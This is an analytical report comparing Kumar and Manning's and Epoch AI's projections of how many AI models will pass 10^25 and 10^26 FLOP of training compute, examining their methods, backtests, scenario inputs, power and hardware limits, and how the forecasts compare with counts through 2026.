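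If the largest run so far is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the relative threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a developer then completes a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26. The count always covers models within a factor of 10 of the largest run, and it depends almost entirely on the largest-model share.

The count stays stable because of the assumptions. Kumar and Manning draw the share from the same distribution every year and keep k close to 1, which rules out a rising or falling trend. If more companies trained models near the frontier each year, the largest-model share would keep falling and the count would rise.

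The count of 14 to 16 models also depends on the choice of distribution. Fifteen models in the top band corresponds to a share of about 0.15, which matches the 2022 value and is near the low end of the historical range. At the 2023 share of 0.37, the same formula gives about six models. The median forecast therefore assumes that compute will be spread across more large models than it was in most of the years Kumar and Manning studied.

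### How much does the backtest prove?

Kumar and Manning checked the method by applying it to the years 2020–2023 and comparing the results with the model counts in the database. Every observed count was inside the 90% interval.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had used the same years to choose the parameters. They set the range for k to match the values from 2017 to 2023. They set the upper limit for the largest-model share high enough to include GPT-3 in 2020, and the lower limit well below Minerva's share in 2022. A stricter test would have set the parameters with data up to 2020 and then predicted the next three years. (Epoch AI tested its own projection in this way.)

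The intervals are also so wide that very different outcomes would have fallen inside them. A share anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 allows between about five and 46 models per order of magnitude. If 90% intervals are the right width, about one observation in ten should fall outside them. None did, which may mean that the intervals are too wide, although the running totals for neighbouring years overlap so much that they hardly count as separate observations.

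The backtest provides little evidence about the forecast's accuracy at the thresholds that matter most here, because by the end of 2023 the data contained only four models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26.

The backtest also used a slightly different version of the method. For 2020 to 2023, Kumar and Manning drew the largest-model share uniformly from its range, but for 2025 to 2028 they give extra weight to low values. The backtest therefore doesn't directly support this weighting, which raises the 2028 median from 137 to 165 models above 10^25 FLOP.

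It does show that the method is consistent with its own data. Kumar and Manning did not fit the model counts directly, so drawing random models from the size bands could have produced far too many or too few. With plausible parameters, the method gave counts in the right range.

### What happens under other assumptions?

Kumar and Manning reran the forecast with different inputs. These are the results for the end of 2028:

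| Assumption | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Largest-model share drawn uniformly | 137 (88 to 287) | 68 (39 to 142) |
| Compute grows about 3.7-fold a year | 150 (88 to 268) | 64 (34 to 123) |
| Compute grows about 4.4-fold a year | 178 (106 to 305) | 87 (50 to 152) |
| Compute grows about 4.9-fold a year | 195 (115 to 363) | 101 (58 to 189) |
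| Training gets 90% of compute, then 70% from 2026 | 221 (132 to 380) | 105 (59 to 183) |
| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 (205 to 637) | 113 (63 to 196) |

The three growth rates come from giving the historical 6.3-fold rate a weight of 10%, a third or a half. Kumar and Manning did not test a rate as low as 3.3-fold, the rate implied by Dean's figure for the world's stock of chips. The simple calculation suggests this rate would lower the 2028 count above 10^25 FLOP by about 15%, to around 140 models. That is well within the published interval, so the misreading of Dean's figure does not invalidate the forecast.

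The higher training shares come from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy. They are far above Dean's 40%, possibly because GATE counts research experiments as training. Kumar and Manning do not resolve the disagreement.

The lower values of k shift compute from the largest models to smaller ones, to allow for smaller models that the notable-models data miss. At k = 0.6, the middle of the tested range, each band has about 2.5 times as many models as the one above it. This makes little difference while a threshold is close to the frontier. At the end of 2025, the median above 10^25 FLOP is 49 models, compared with 45 in the main forecast. But by 2028, the largest runs are more than a thousand times the threshold, and the total is more than twice as high as in the main forecast.

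Kumar and Manning also tested k between 0.7 and 0.9, but readers can't rely on the table for that case. Every number in it matches the table for GATE's training shares. The two assumptions affect the forecast differently, so at least one table must be wrong.

The 2024 figures suggest that the error is in the table for k. Because GPT-4o fixes the size of the largest model that year, raising the training share from 40% to 90% should roughly double the number of new models, and the printed total does rise from about 23 to 46. Changing k should have a much smaller effect. The total is 23 when k is around 1 and 19 when k is around 0.6, so a k of 0.8 should give about 21, not the printed 46.

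The paper therefore seems to omit the correct results for k between 0.7 and 0.9. Kumar and Manning had not posted a corrected version by January 2026, so confirming this would require their code or a later revision. With k = 0.8, the simple calculation gives about 250 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but it also overshoots the published medians for other values of k. The printed 221 could therefore be close to correct by accident, even though the numbers for 2024 and 2025 are clearly too high.

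## How does Epoch AI's projection to 2030 work?

Epoch AI starts from the largest training run of each year and places every other model relative to it, whereas Kumar and Manning start from total AI compute and divide it among models. Epoch AI's median projection, published in May 2025, is 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030.

The projection has six inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Differs between scenarios? |
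|---|---|---|
| Investment | Purchase cost of the cluster that does the largest training run | Yes |
| Price-performance | FLOP per second for each dollar of hardware | No |
| Run duration | Length of the largest training run | No |
| Compute distribution | How far below the largest run other models have fallen in the past | No |
| Models near the frontier | Models with more than 10% of the compute of the largest run so far | Yes |
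| Total models | Notable models released in the year | Yes |

Investment, price-performance and duration give the compute of the largest run. The other inputs determine the number of other models and the size of each.

### From dollars to FLOP

The compute of the largest run is a product of three numbers:

C = I × R × L

I is the price of the cluster in dollars, R is the FLOP per second that a dollar of hardware achieves in practice, and L is the length of the run in seconds. This is the hardware formula with the cluster's price in place of the number of chips.

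To find R, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's H100 chip. In training, an H100 performs roughly 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which could be achieved with 16-bit numbers at 50% utilisation or 8-bit numbers at 25%. It costs $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the servers and networking. At the geometric mean of about $34,000, one dollar buys 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP per second.

That is the value for July 2023, ten months after the chip came out, because models trained on a new chip take time to appear. Chips then get about 1.4 times faster each year while their prices rise slowly, so R grows about 1.3-fold a year. By the start of 2030, R has grown 5.5-fold, to 8.0 × 10^10.

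The length of a training run starts at 100 days, in line with runs such as GPT-4's and Grok-3's. At the low end of Epoch AI's range it stays there, because competition pushes developers to release models often. At the high end it grows towards nine months, which Epoch AI estimates is the longest run that would make economic sense. The middle of that range in 2030 is about 160 days, or 1.4 × 10^7 seconds. Erben and colleagues put typical runs today at two to four months, so Epoch AI is assuming that runs will get longer.

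With the median scenario's $200 billion cluster, the result is:

(2 × 10^11) × (8.0 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^7) ≈ 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP

That is 22,000 times the EU's upper threshold and almost 500 times the estimate for Grok-3.

The $200 billion is the price of the hardware, not the cost of the run, because the owner can use the hardware again. If the cluster loses 36% of its value each year, the rate Epoch AI uses elsewhere in its report, 160 days of use would cost about $36 billion.

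The same formula gives 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP for the start of 2025, assuming a $3 billion cluster and a 100-day run. This is about 20% above the estimate for Grok-3. The agreement is not independent evidence, because Epoch AI chose the $3 billion figure to match the cost of the leading clusters of the time, including the one that trained Grok-3.

But the published inputs are not quite consistent. According to Epoch AI, the median scenario continues the historical 4.6-fold annual growth in training compute, with investment growing about threefold a year. Yet investment needs to grow only 2.3-fold a year to go from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, and at that rate compute grows 3.3-fold a year. If compute grew 4.6-fold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, five times the result above. A late cut to the 2030 investment figure, from about $300 billion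 to $200 billion, explains only part of the gap.

Epoch AI's other work supports a figure between the two. It found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, which is closer to 2.3 than to 3. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need a thousand times the compute of the largest models when it was written, or roughly 5 × 10^29 FLOP. The difference has a limited effect on the count above 10^26 FLOP, because all these compute figures are more than three orders of magnitude above that threshold.

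### From the largest run to the other models

To place the other models, Epoch AI used the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time and measured how far each model was above or below the line. For example, a model two orders of magnitude below the line used a hundredth of the compute that was typical at its release. Epoch AI pooled these distances from all the years into one histogram, with a few models at the top and many far below. It then rescaled the histogram so that its top value matches the compute of the largest run.

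The next step adjusts the histogram so that the right number of models is within a factor of ten of the largest. In the median scenario for 2030, 11 of the year's 162 models, or 7%, have to be in this band. If the historical histogram put only 5% there (an invented figure), the adjustment would move about three models up from lower bands, leaving the total at 162.

The program then draws 162 models at random from the adjusted histogram and counts those above the threshold. If the largest run uses 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP, a model must use more than about 1/2,200 as much to count as above 10^26 FLOP. Adding up the yearly counts gives the running total.

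Total compute is an output of this procedure, which sets no limit on it. In the median scenario, it is about five times the compute of the largest run.

### What do the three scenarios assume?

Epoch AI ran the projection with three sets of inputs. In this table, the compute of the largest run comes from the formula above, and the rest are Epoch AI's figures:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
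|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 | 1 × 10^30 |
| Notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors. Developers finish the clusters they are already building, such as one of 400,000 Nvidia chips that would cost about $17 billion, and then spending levels off. Only one or two developers keep spending at that level, so three models a year are near the frontier, which is the historical median. Epoch AI acknowledges that low investment and high concentration will not necessarily occur together, but it combined them because they give the lowest plausible count.

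The median scenario extends past trends, with the number of notable models growing 18% a year and the number near the frontier growing 11%. This gives 162 notable models in 2030. Elsewhere in the report, Epoch AI extends what appears to be the same 18% trend but gets 140, a difference of about one year's growth.

The projection depends heavily on whether the number of notable models grows by a fixed percentage or a fixed amount each year. A straight line that adds three or four models a year fits the data for 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth does, but exponential growth fits better if the data start in 2000. Epoch AI uses the straight line for its conservative scenario and exponential growth for its median, partly because the number of AI publications has grown exponentially. The straight line gives 68 models a year by 2030, while exponential growth gives 162.

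In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to bring in trillions of dollars within a decade. The recorded number of notable models with compute estimates has fallen slightly since 2021, but the scenario assumes the whole fall is a reporting lag and extends the 25% annual growth of 2010 to 2021. An earlier copy of the database gives some support for this assumption. In that copy, made a year before, the fall begins in an earlier year, as it would if recent models were slow to be recorded. Epoch AI accepts that part of the fall could be real.

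The aggressive figure for models near the frontier, a constant 18% of all notable models, has weaker support. Epoch AI chose that percentage mainly to make the results agree with a forecast by its own staff. In July 2024, their average 90th-percentile forecast was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

The scenarios differ in how many models developers release and in what share of them is large. Working backwards from 2030 at each scenario's growth rate gives roughly 290, 510 and 830 notable models released from 2025 to 2029, of which about 21%, 46% and 63% are above 10^26 FLOP. The aggressive scenario has more models above this threshold than the median scenario, more because of its higher number of releases (1.6 times the median) than because of its higher share above the threshold (1.4 times).

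Spending on at least one data centre has already passed the conservative scenario's plateau. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had a capital cost of $35 billion. The comparison is indirect because this figure covers more than computing hardware and a single training run may use only part of the site. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If price-performance grows 1.3-fold a year, spending on the largest site is growing about 2.5-fold a year, close to the median scenario's path.

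### How many models would be above 10^25 FLOP?

Epoch AI gives counts for 10^26 FLOP and above in its text, but shows the median path for 10^25 only in a plot. The published numbers are enough to roughly reconstruct that path.

The method relies on the distribution of training compute keeping about the same shape relative to the largest training run. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the compute used in the largest run grows tenfold in a year and a half. The share of new models above 10^25 FLOP in one year should therefore match the share above 10^26 FLOP a year and a half later.

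The median counts imply about 20 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 155 in 2028 and 2029 together. These are 24%, 51% and 61% of the notable models released in each period. Shifted back by a year and a half, they suggest that about 37% of notable models were above 10^25 in 2025, rising to 56% in 2026 and at least 61% from 2027. Adding these models to the 24 that were above 10^25 at the end of 2024 gives:

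| By the start of | Above 10^26 FLOP (published) | Above 10^25 FLOP (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | about 50 |
| 2027 | 30 | about 95 |
| 2028 | 80 | about 155 |
| 2030 | 235 | about 310 to 410 |

The range for 2030 extends from 61% of the notable models released in 2028 and 2029 to all of them. If the largest training run grew only 3.3-fold a year, the figures for 2026 to 2028 would be about ten models higher. The report's interactive tool is a better source for exact values.

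Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data for a separate forecast of models above 10^25 FLOP, covering August 2025 to August 2026. Their confidence intervals range from 25 to 2,007 models. The low end is below the 33 models Epoch AI had already listed by mid-2025, and the high end is far above the total number of notable models in any of the three scenarios.

### Why the projection misses smaller models

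The projection includes only notable models with compute estimates, so the true number of models above 10^23 FLOP could be four or more times higher.

The method also limits how many models it can count above any threshold, because it draws a fixed number of models each year. In the median scenario, that number is about 70 notable models for 2025. Between October 2024 and March 2026, the number of known models above 10^23 FLOP grew by about 16 a month, or 190 a year. Even if all 70 notable models were above 10^23 FLOP, the projection would miss almost two thirds of the new models above that threshold.

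The count above 10^26 FLOP will have the same problem by 2030, because in the median scenario the largest run will be about 3.3 orders of magnitude above that threshold. Many models above 10^26 FLOP will then be too ordinary to qualify as notable, so the figure of 235 could be far below the true total.

### Which inputs matter most?

Epoch AI tested each input by moving it from its lowest value to its highest, keeping the others fixed, and measuring how much the number of models above 10^26 FLOP changed.

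At first, the assumed number of models near the frontier has the largest effect on the projected count of models above 10^26 FLOP. When Grok-3 was the largest run, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the frontier band started at 4.6 × 10^25. Every model above 10^26 was in the band, so assuming more models near the frontier raised the count. By 2030 the band starts at about 2 × 10^28 in the median scenario, so most models above 10^26 are below it and the assumption hardly affects the count.

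The total number of models affects the projection throughout, and increasingly over time. Doubling the number of models drawn from the same distribution doubles the expected number above the threshold. In 2030, the conservative and aggressive totals differ by a factor of 4.6.

The compute distribution also matters throughout, because it determines how many models are far below the largest run. Epoch AI tested its effect by replacing the 2010 distribution with the 2017 one, which has a very different shape.

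Investment has a smaller effect. Doubling it doubles the compute of every model in the projection, but adds to the count only those models that were between half the threshold and the threshold. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the largest run would reach any given size about five and a half months earlier.

Price-performance and duration also multiply the compute of every model, but Epoch AI puts their uncertainty at a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030. The factor of 300 does not match the scenarios, which range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of only 33. Investment is still the most uncertain of the three, but by much less than the report suggests.

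### Would there be enough power?

The scenarios set the cost of the largest cluster, but developers would also need hardware and electricity for all the other models. To check whether this was realistic, Epoch AI added up the compute of every projected model in a year. It then calculated how many of the best available chips, running all year, could supply that compute and how much power they would need.

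In the first version, the largest clusters of 2030 cost about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Both scenarios needed more power than Epoch AI considered reasonable, so it reduced the clusters to $200 billion and $1 trillion. The revised scenarios need this much power for training:

| Year | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 1 GW | about 5 GW |
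| 2030 | about 50 GW | about 700 GW |

For comparison, AI data centres worldwide had an estimated 11 GW of capacity in 2024, and Epoch AI expects about 100 GW in 2030.

The median scenario thus uses half of the world's expected AI power for the final training runs of notable models. Epoch AI considers this feasible, but the share may be too high. If final runs used less than half of the industry's research and development compute in 2030, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, research and development would need more than the expected 100 GW, leaving none for serving users.

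The aggressive scenario needs about 700 GW of power, about seven times the expected amount. Its hardware would cost up to $13 trillion, almost half the annual output of the US economy. Epoch AI calls this "plausible but unlikely" and notes that 700 GW is about as high as the top estimate in a report by the research organisation RAND. But elsewhere it gives the range of RAND's forecasts as 45 to 327 GW. If 327 GW is the right upper limit, the scenario needs more than twice as much power as the highest forecast.

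Cutting the median cluster from $300 billion to $200 billion probably changed the counts very little, because a one-third cut equals about three months of growth in compute at the historical rate.

Epoch AI also used its staff's judgement as a guide. On 24 March 2025, 13 employees forecast investment in the largest training run of 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027. The paths Epoch AI chose for these inputs roughly pass through the average forecasts. This agreement makes an obvious mistake in the scenarios less likely, but it adds little independent evidence because the employees already knew the trends behind the scenarios.

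### How well did the method do on past data?

Epoch AI backtested its method by using data up to a cutoff year to predict the number of new models in 2024 above each of four high compute thresholds. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models with data up to 2022 and 8.5 with data up to 2019.

Unlike Kumar and Manning's backtest, this one kept the outcome separate from the data used to make the prediction. The five-year test was also hard because the data stopped before OpenAI released GPT-3 and developers began to spend heavily on language models.

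The main weakness of the backtest is that Epoch AI tested a simpler method than the one behind its projection. It extended the average trend in training compute instead of calculating the largest run from investment, price-performance and duration, and it did not rebuild the compute distribution from its inputs. The backtest therefore supports the idea that compute trends can predict model counts, but it does not show whether Epoch AI can forecast investment or whether the three scenarios cover the right range.

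Both tests also predict the same year, so anything unusual about 2024 affects both results. If the recorded count for 2024 was still incomplete, which is why Kumar and Manning left that year out, a correct prediction would have looked too high.

An average error of 5 or 8.5 models is also hard to apply to 2030. An error of that size is serious if ten models crossed the threshold in 2024, but minor if 50 did. The projected counts for the end of the decade are much larger than those in the backtest, so their errors would probably be larger too.

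### What do the 80% intervals leave out?

Epoch AI draws an 80% confidence interval around each scenario's path. These intervals reflect uncertainty only in price-performance, run duration and the compute distribution. Epoch AI found in a sensitivity analysis that price-performance and duration hardly matter, so most of the intervals' width presumably comes from the compute distribution.

Each scenario uses fixed paths for investment, the total number of models and the number of models near the frontier. The interval around the median path therefore shows how the count could vary if all three followed their past trends exactly, and the true uncertainty is much greater.

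The range from 61 to 528 models covers changes in these inputs, but it is not a confidence interval. Epoch AI describes the outer scenarios as plausible extremes and gives no probability that the count will fall between them. Investment could also boom while only three models a year come near the frontier, but none of the three scenarios covers that mixed outcome.

The intervals and scenarios both leave out some uncertainties. More efficient algorithms could reduce the need for large runs, or make them more profitable and attract more investment. Epoch AI cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year but leaves this progress out of the projection because there is little evidence about which effect would be stronger. Epoch AI also treats the projection's inputs as independent, although high investment could speed up chip development, and faster chip development could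 make it wasteful to spend nine months training on ageing hardware.

Developers could also move compute from training to answering users' requests, as they already do to some extent with reasoning models. Epoch AI leaves open how this would affect training. It thinks a shortage of training data is unlikely to stop growth before 2030, and expects power and chip manufacturing to be tighter limits.

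## How do the two projections compare, and how have they held up?

The two projections give similar numbers of models above 10^26 FLOP for the end of 2026 but very different numbers for the end of 2027. Kumar and Manning give totals for the end of each year and Epoch AI gives totals for the start, so Kumar and Manning's total for the end of 2026 corresponds to Epoch AI's for the start of 2027.

### The counts on the same dates

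This table converts everything to year-ends. The figures in brackets are 90% intervals.

| End of | Above 10^25: Kumar and Manning | Above 10^25: Epoch AI | Above 10^26: Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26: Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | about 50 | 7 (3 to 11) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | about 95 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | about 155 | 47 (27 to 81) | about 80 |
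| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | no figure | 81 (45 to 148) | about 140 to 155 |

Epoch AI's column for 10^25 is the rough reconstruction from its 10^26 counts. The 10^26 figure for 2028 is an interpolation between Epoch AI's counts of 80 models at the end of 2027 and 235 at the end of 2029. Epoch AI describes the growth as accelerating but slower than exponential, so the 2028 figure can only fall within a narrow range.

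The two projections for models above 10^26 FLOP differ by six models at the end of 2026 and by 33 at the end of 2027. By the end of 2028, Epoch AI's median is close to the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. In both median projections, the first models above 10^28 FLOP appear in 2028.

### Why do the projections diverge?

Kumar and Manning's cut in the share of compute that goes to training, from 40% to 30% in 2027, explains very little of the gap that opens between the two projections at that point. Their method produces about 15 new models per order of magnitude of compute each year, so cutting training compute by a quarter removes only about two.

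The growth of the largest run matters more. In the simple version of Kumar and Manning's calculation, the largest run of 2027 uses 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP. On Epoch AI's median path, the largest run reaches about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2027 if compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate its published inputs imply, or 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP if compute grows 4.6-fold a year, its stated rate. Using those larger runs in Kumar and Manning's method would add 6 to 11 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027. The gap between the two projections that year is 27 new models, because Kumar and Manning's medians imply 23 and Epoch AI's imply 50.

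Most of the gap comes from models well below the largest run. The table splits each year's new models above 10^26 FLOP into those within a factor of ten of the largest run so far and the rest. The split is approximate because it subtracts one median from another.

| | 2026: within a factor of ten | 2026: further below | 2027: within a factor of ten | 2027: further below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 15 | 2 | 16 | 7 |
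| Epoch AI | 7 | 13 | 8 | 42 |

The two projections agree closely for the end of 2026 partly by coincidence. Kumar and Manning project twice as many models near the frontier, while Epoch AI projects many more below it, and these differences nearly cancel in that one year.

They stop cancelling because the frontier moves away from the threshold. Epoch AI draws about 100 notable models for 2027 from a distribution in which most are far smaller than the largest. As the largest run grows, the whole distribution moves up, and the range containing most of the models passes 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning spread models almost evenly across the orders of magnitude, so their distribution has no such concentration. When they shifted compute towards smaller models by lowering the allocation gradient to between 0.5 and 0.7, their median for the end of 2028 rose from 81 to 113, closing about half the gap.

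The historical data partly support each projection. Kumar and Manning found 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2020 to 2023. Epoch AI's trend, which starts in 2010, implies only about five for 2023 and does not reach 11 until 2030, so it looks too low near the frontier. At lower levels of compute, the database misses many models, which suggests that Kumar and Manning's even spread puts too few models there. Correcting both weaknesses would give a higher count than either projection.

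### Is their agreement independent evidence?

Both projections start from the same database of notable models. If that database omits some kinds of models, such as those that few people cite or use, both counts will be too low. The teams also consulted each other's sources. Kumar and Manning thank David Owen and Josh You of Epoch AI for their feedback, and Epoch AI thanks Romeo Dean, whose compute forecast supplied most of Kumar and Manning's growth rate.

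The agreement for 2026 shows that two quite different calculations can produce similar short-term counts from the same data, but it is not evidence that the data are complete.

### How do the projections compare with the counts for 10^25?

An incomplete count can show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. If researchers had found 70 models by the end of 2025, a forecast of 45 would have been too low. If they have found 33, the other 12 may exist but be unlisted.

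In the earliest comparison, Kumar and Manning's median projection for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI counted 24. The close match is weak evidence of the projection's accuracy, because Kumar and Manning had taken the size of that year's largest model from the database, making their figure only partly a prediction.

There is no full count for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's list of 33 models stops in May. The total had risen by nine since the end of 2024, or about 1.8 a month. At that pace it would have reached about 46 by December, close to both projections (45 and about 50), though some of the nine may have been older models that researchers found late.

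The range of possible true counts is much wider:

- **Low end: about 32.** This starts from 29, the bottom of the expected count for the mid-2025 list, and adds three models from later that year: GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.
- **High end: about 68.** This starts from 55, which includes all 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out, and adds 13 for seven more months at the same pace.

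Kumar and Manning's 90% interval is 32 to 64, so almost any count consistent with the evidence would fall inside it. The 2025 data don't contradict either projection, but they are too weak to test either one seriously.

The end of 2026 is even less certain. In May 2025, about one in ten known models above 10^23 FLOP was also above 10^25. The same share of the 521 models in the late-2026 database would be 53, which is probably too low because training runs have grown since. Extending the pace of early 2025 gives 67, or 89 if all the undecided models are counted. Kumar and Manning's projection of 77 would require developers to have released about 2.3 models above 10^25 FLOP a month since May 2025. Epoch AI's 95 would require about 3.3 a month, and neither pace is implausible.

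### How many models above 10^26 can anyone name?

At 10^26 FLOP there are few enough candidates from 2025 to list:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Largest run known to Epoch AI |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware and company statements |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 to 5 × 10^26 | Forum estimate from likely model size |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 to 5 × 10^26 | Forum estimate from likely model size |
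| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 or about 2 × 10^26 | Benchmark scores or cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative, could be as low as 5 × 10^25 |

The estimates for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment that says both models are probably a size suited to 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute.

GPT-4.5 has two training compute estimates because the evidence conflicts. Its benchmark scores suggest less than 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI, in an illustration, uses a figure of about $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and it estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, $200 million would pay for about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

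There are six candidates, but only the two Grok models have fairly firm estimates, and those two may share a base model. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2025 is seven, with an interval of 3 to 11, and Epoch AI's is about ten. Researchers rarely overlook a model at this scale, although they may misjudge its size. Both medians were therefore probably a little high, Epoch AI's more so.

For the end of 2026, the medians are 24 and about 30. The only 2026 model with even an informal estimate here is Anthropic's Mythos, at about 10^27 FLOP, which would bring the number of candidates to seven. That is below the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval (12), but it doesn't show that the forecast failed, because nobody appears to have published a systematic list for 2026. The true count could be 10 or 40.

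### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

Developers began shifting training compute towards post-training around September 2024, several months before the two projections came out. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the projections, in August 2025. The next month, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier whole-numbered versions of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. The median estimate for GPT-5 is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only a little over twice as much as GPT-4.

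Before the shift, most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pre-training, the first stage, as in post-training. Developers then learned to use far more post-training compute effectively through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can reduce the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance by roughly ten times. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

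OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and computing power for the necessary experiments, and was under competitive pressure to release something soon.

This change should lower the count of models above 10^26 FLOP much more than the count above 10^25. If a developer replaces a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP with one of 2 × 10^25, the model drops out of the 10^26 count but stays in the 10^25 count. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Had they kept up with the fivefold annual growth of the largest runs, they would have used more than 50 times GPT-4's compute. The shift is therefore a good reason to expect fewer models above 10^26 in 2025 and 2026 than either team projected,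 with little change at 10^25.

The effect may not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training compute started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match it in eight months, and further increases would then raise the total substantially. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there appears to be no public estimate of its compute.

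Larger post-training runs also make the counting rule less satisfactory. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then makes three versions of it, each with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training. Each version totals 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the family passes 10^26. But the base model and its three versions together count as one distinct training run, even though each round of post-training alone used six times the EU's upper threshold.

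### Did the largest runs grow as projected?

The size of the largest run is easier to check than the number of models. The table uses the simple version of Kumar and Manning's calculation and, for Epoch AI, the median path at the middle of each year, with growth of 3.3-fold to 4.6-fold.

| Year | Kumar and Manning (FLOP) | Epoch AI (FLOP) | Largest public estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
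| 2026 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 3.4 to 5.5 × 10^27 | about 10^27 (Mythos) |

Kumar and Manning's path is closer in both years. The figure for Mythos deserves little weight, since it is an inference from Anthropic's total supply of computing power, and another developer may have trained a larger model. If the figure is right, the largest run is about a year behind Epoch AI's median path. If all other models were similarly delayed, the projected 30 models above 10^26 FLOP would arrive around the end of 2027.

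Forecasts made after GPT-5 may have overcorrected. In late 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. He estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work at the start of 2025. Mythos may have reached that scale a year earlier than he expected.

### Was there enough hardware?

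A shortage of hardware can't explain a low count above 10^26 FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could perform 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. That is about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP a month, nearly enough to train Grok 4. Over a year, the site could train 58 models with 10^26 FLOP each. The two projections include only 17 and 20 new models above that level in 2026 across all developers.

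Lee expected Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, to more than double Atlanta's figure by the end of 2026. In November 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2's capacity at 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for about 74 GPT-4-scale runs a month, more than triple Atlanta's figure.

Cost isn't a tight limit either. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $100 million, so 20 would cost about $2 billion. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends mainly on how many developers choose to train at that scale and how often.

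Hardware matters more for the very largest runs. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to have capacity for over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. A 100-day run on the whole site would use about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, close to the 1.8 × 10^28 that the simple version of Kumar and Manning's calculation gives for 2028. Epoch AI's median path is at least twice as high by the middle of that year. To match it, developers would have to combine sites, train for longer or use lower precision than the 16-bit Lee's figures assume.

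### Newer evidence on the inputs

No newer projection of model counts appears to have replaced these two. More recent work covers their inputs, and some of its findings would raise the projected counts while others would lower them.

The leading developers' compute has grown at least as fast as Kumar and Manning assumed for AI as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The world's AI compute is growing more slowly, but the leading developers could outpace it because most of it probably does not go to frontier AI. As they take a larger share, their growth will depend more on total chip production. That would slow the growth of the largest training runs, but it would not necessarily reduce the number of smaller developers crossing 10^25 FLOP.

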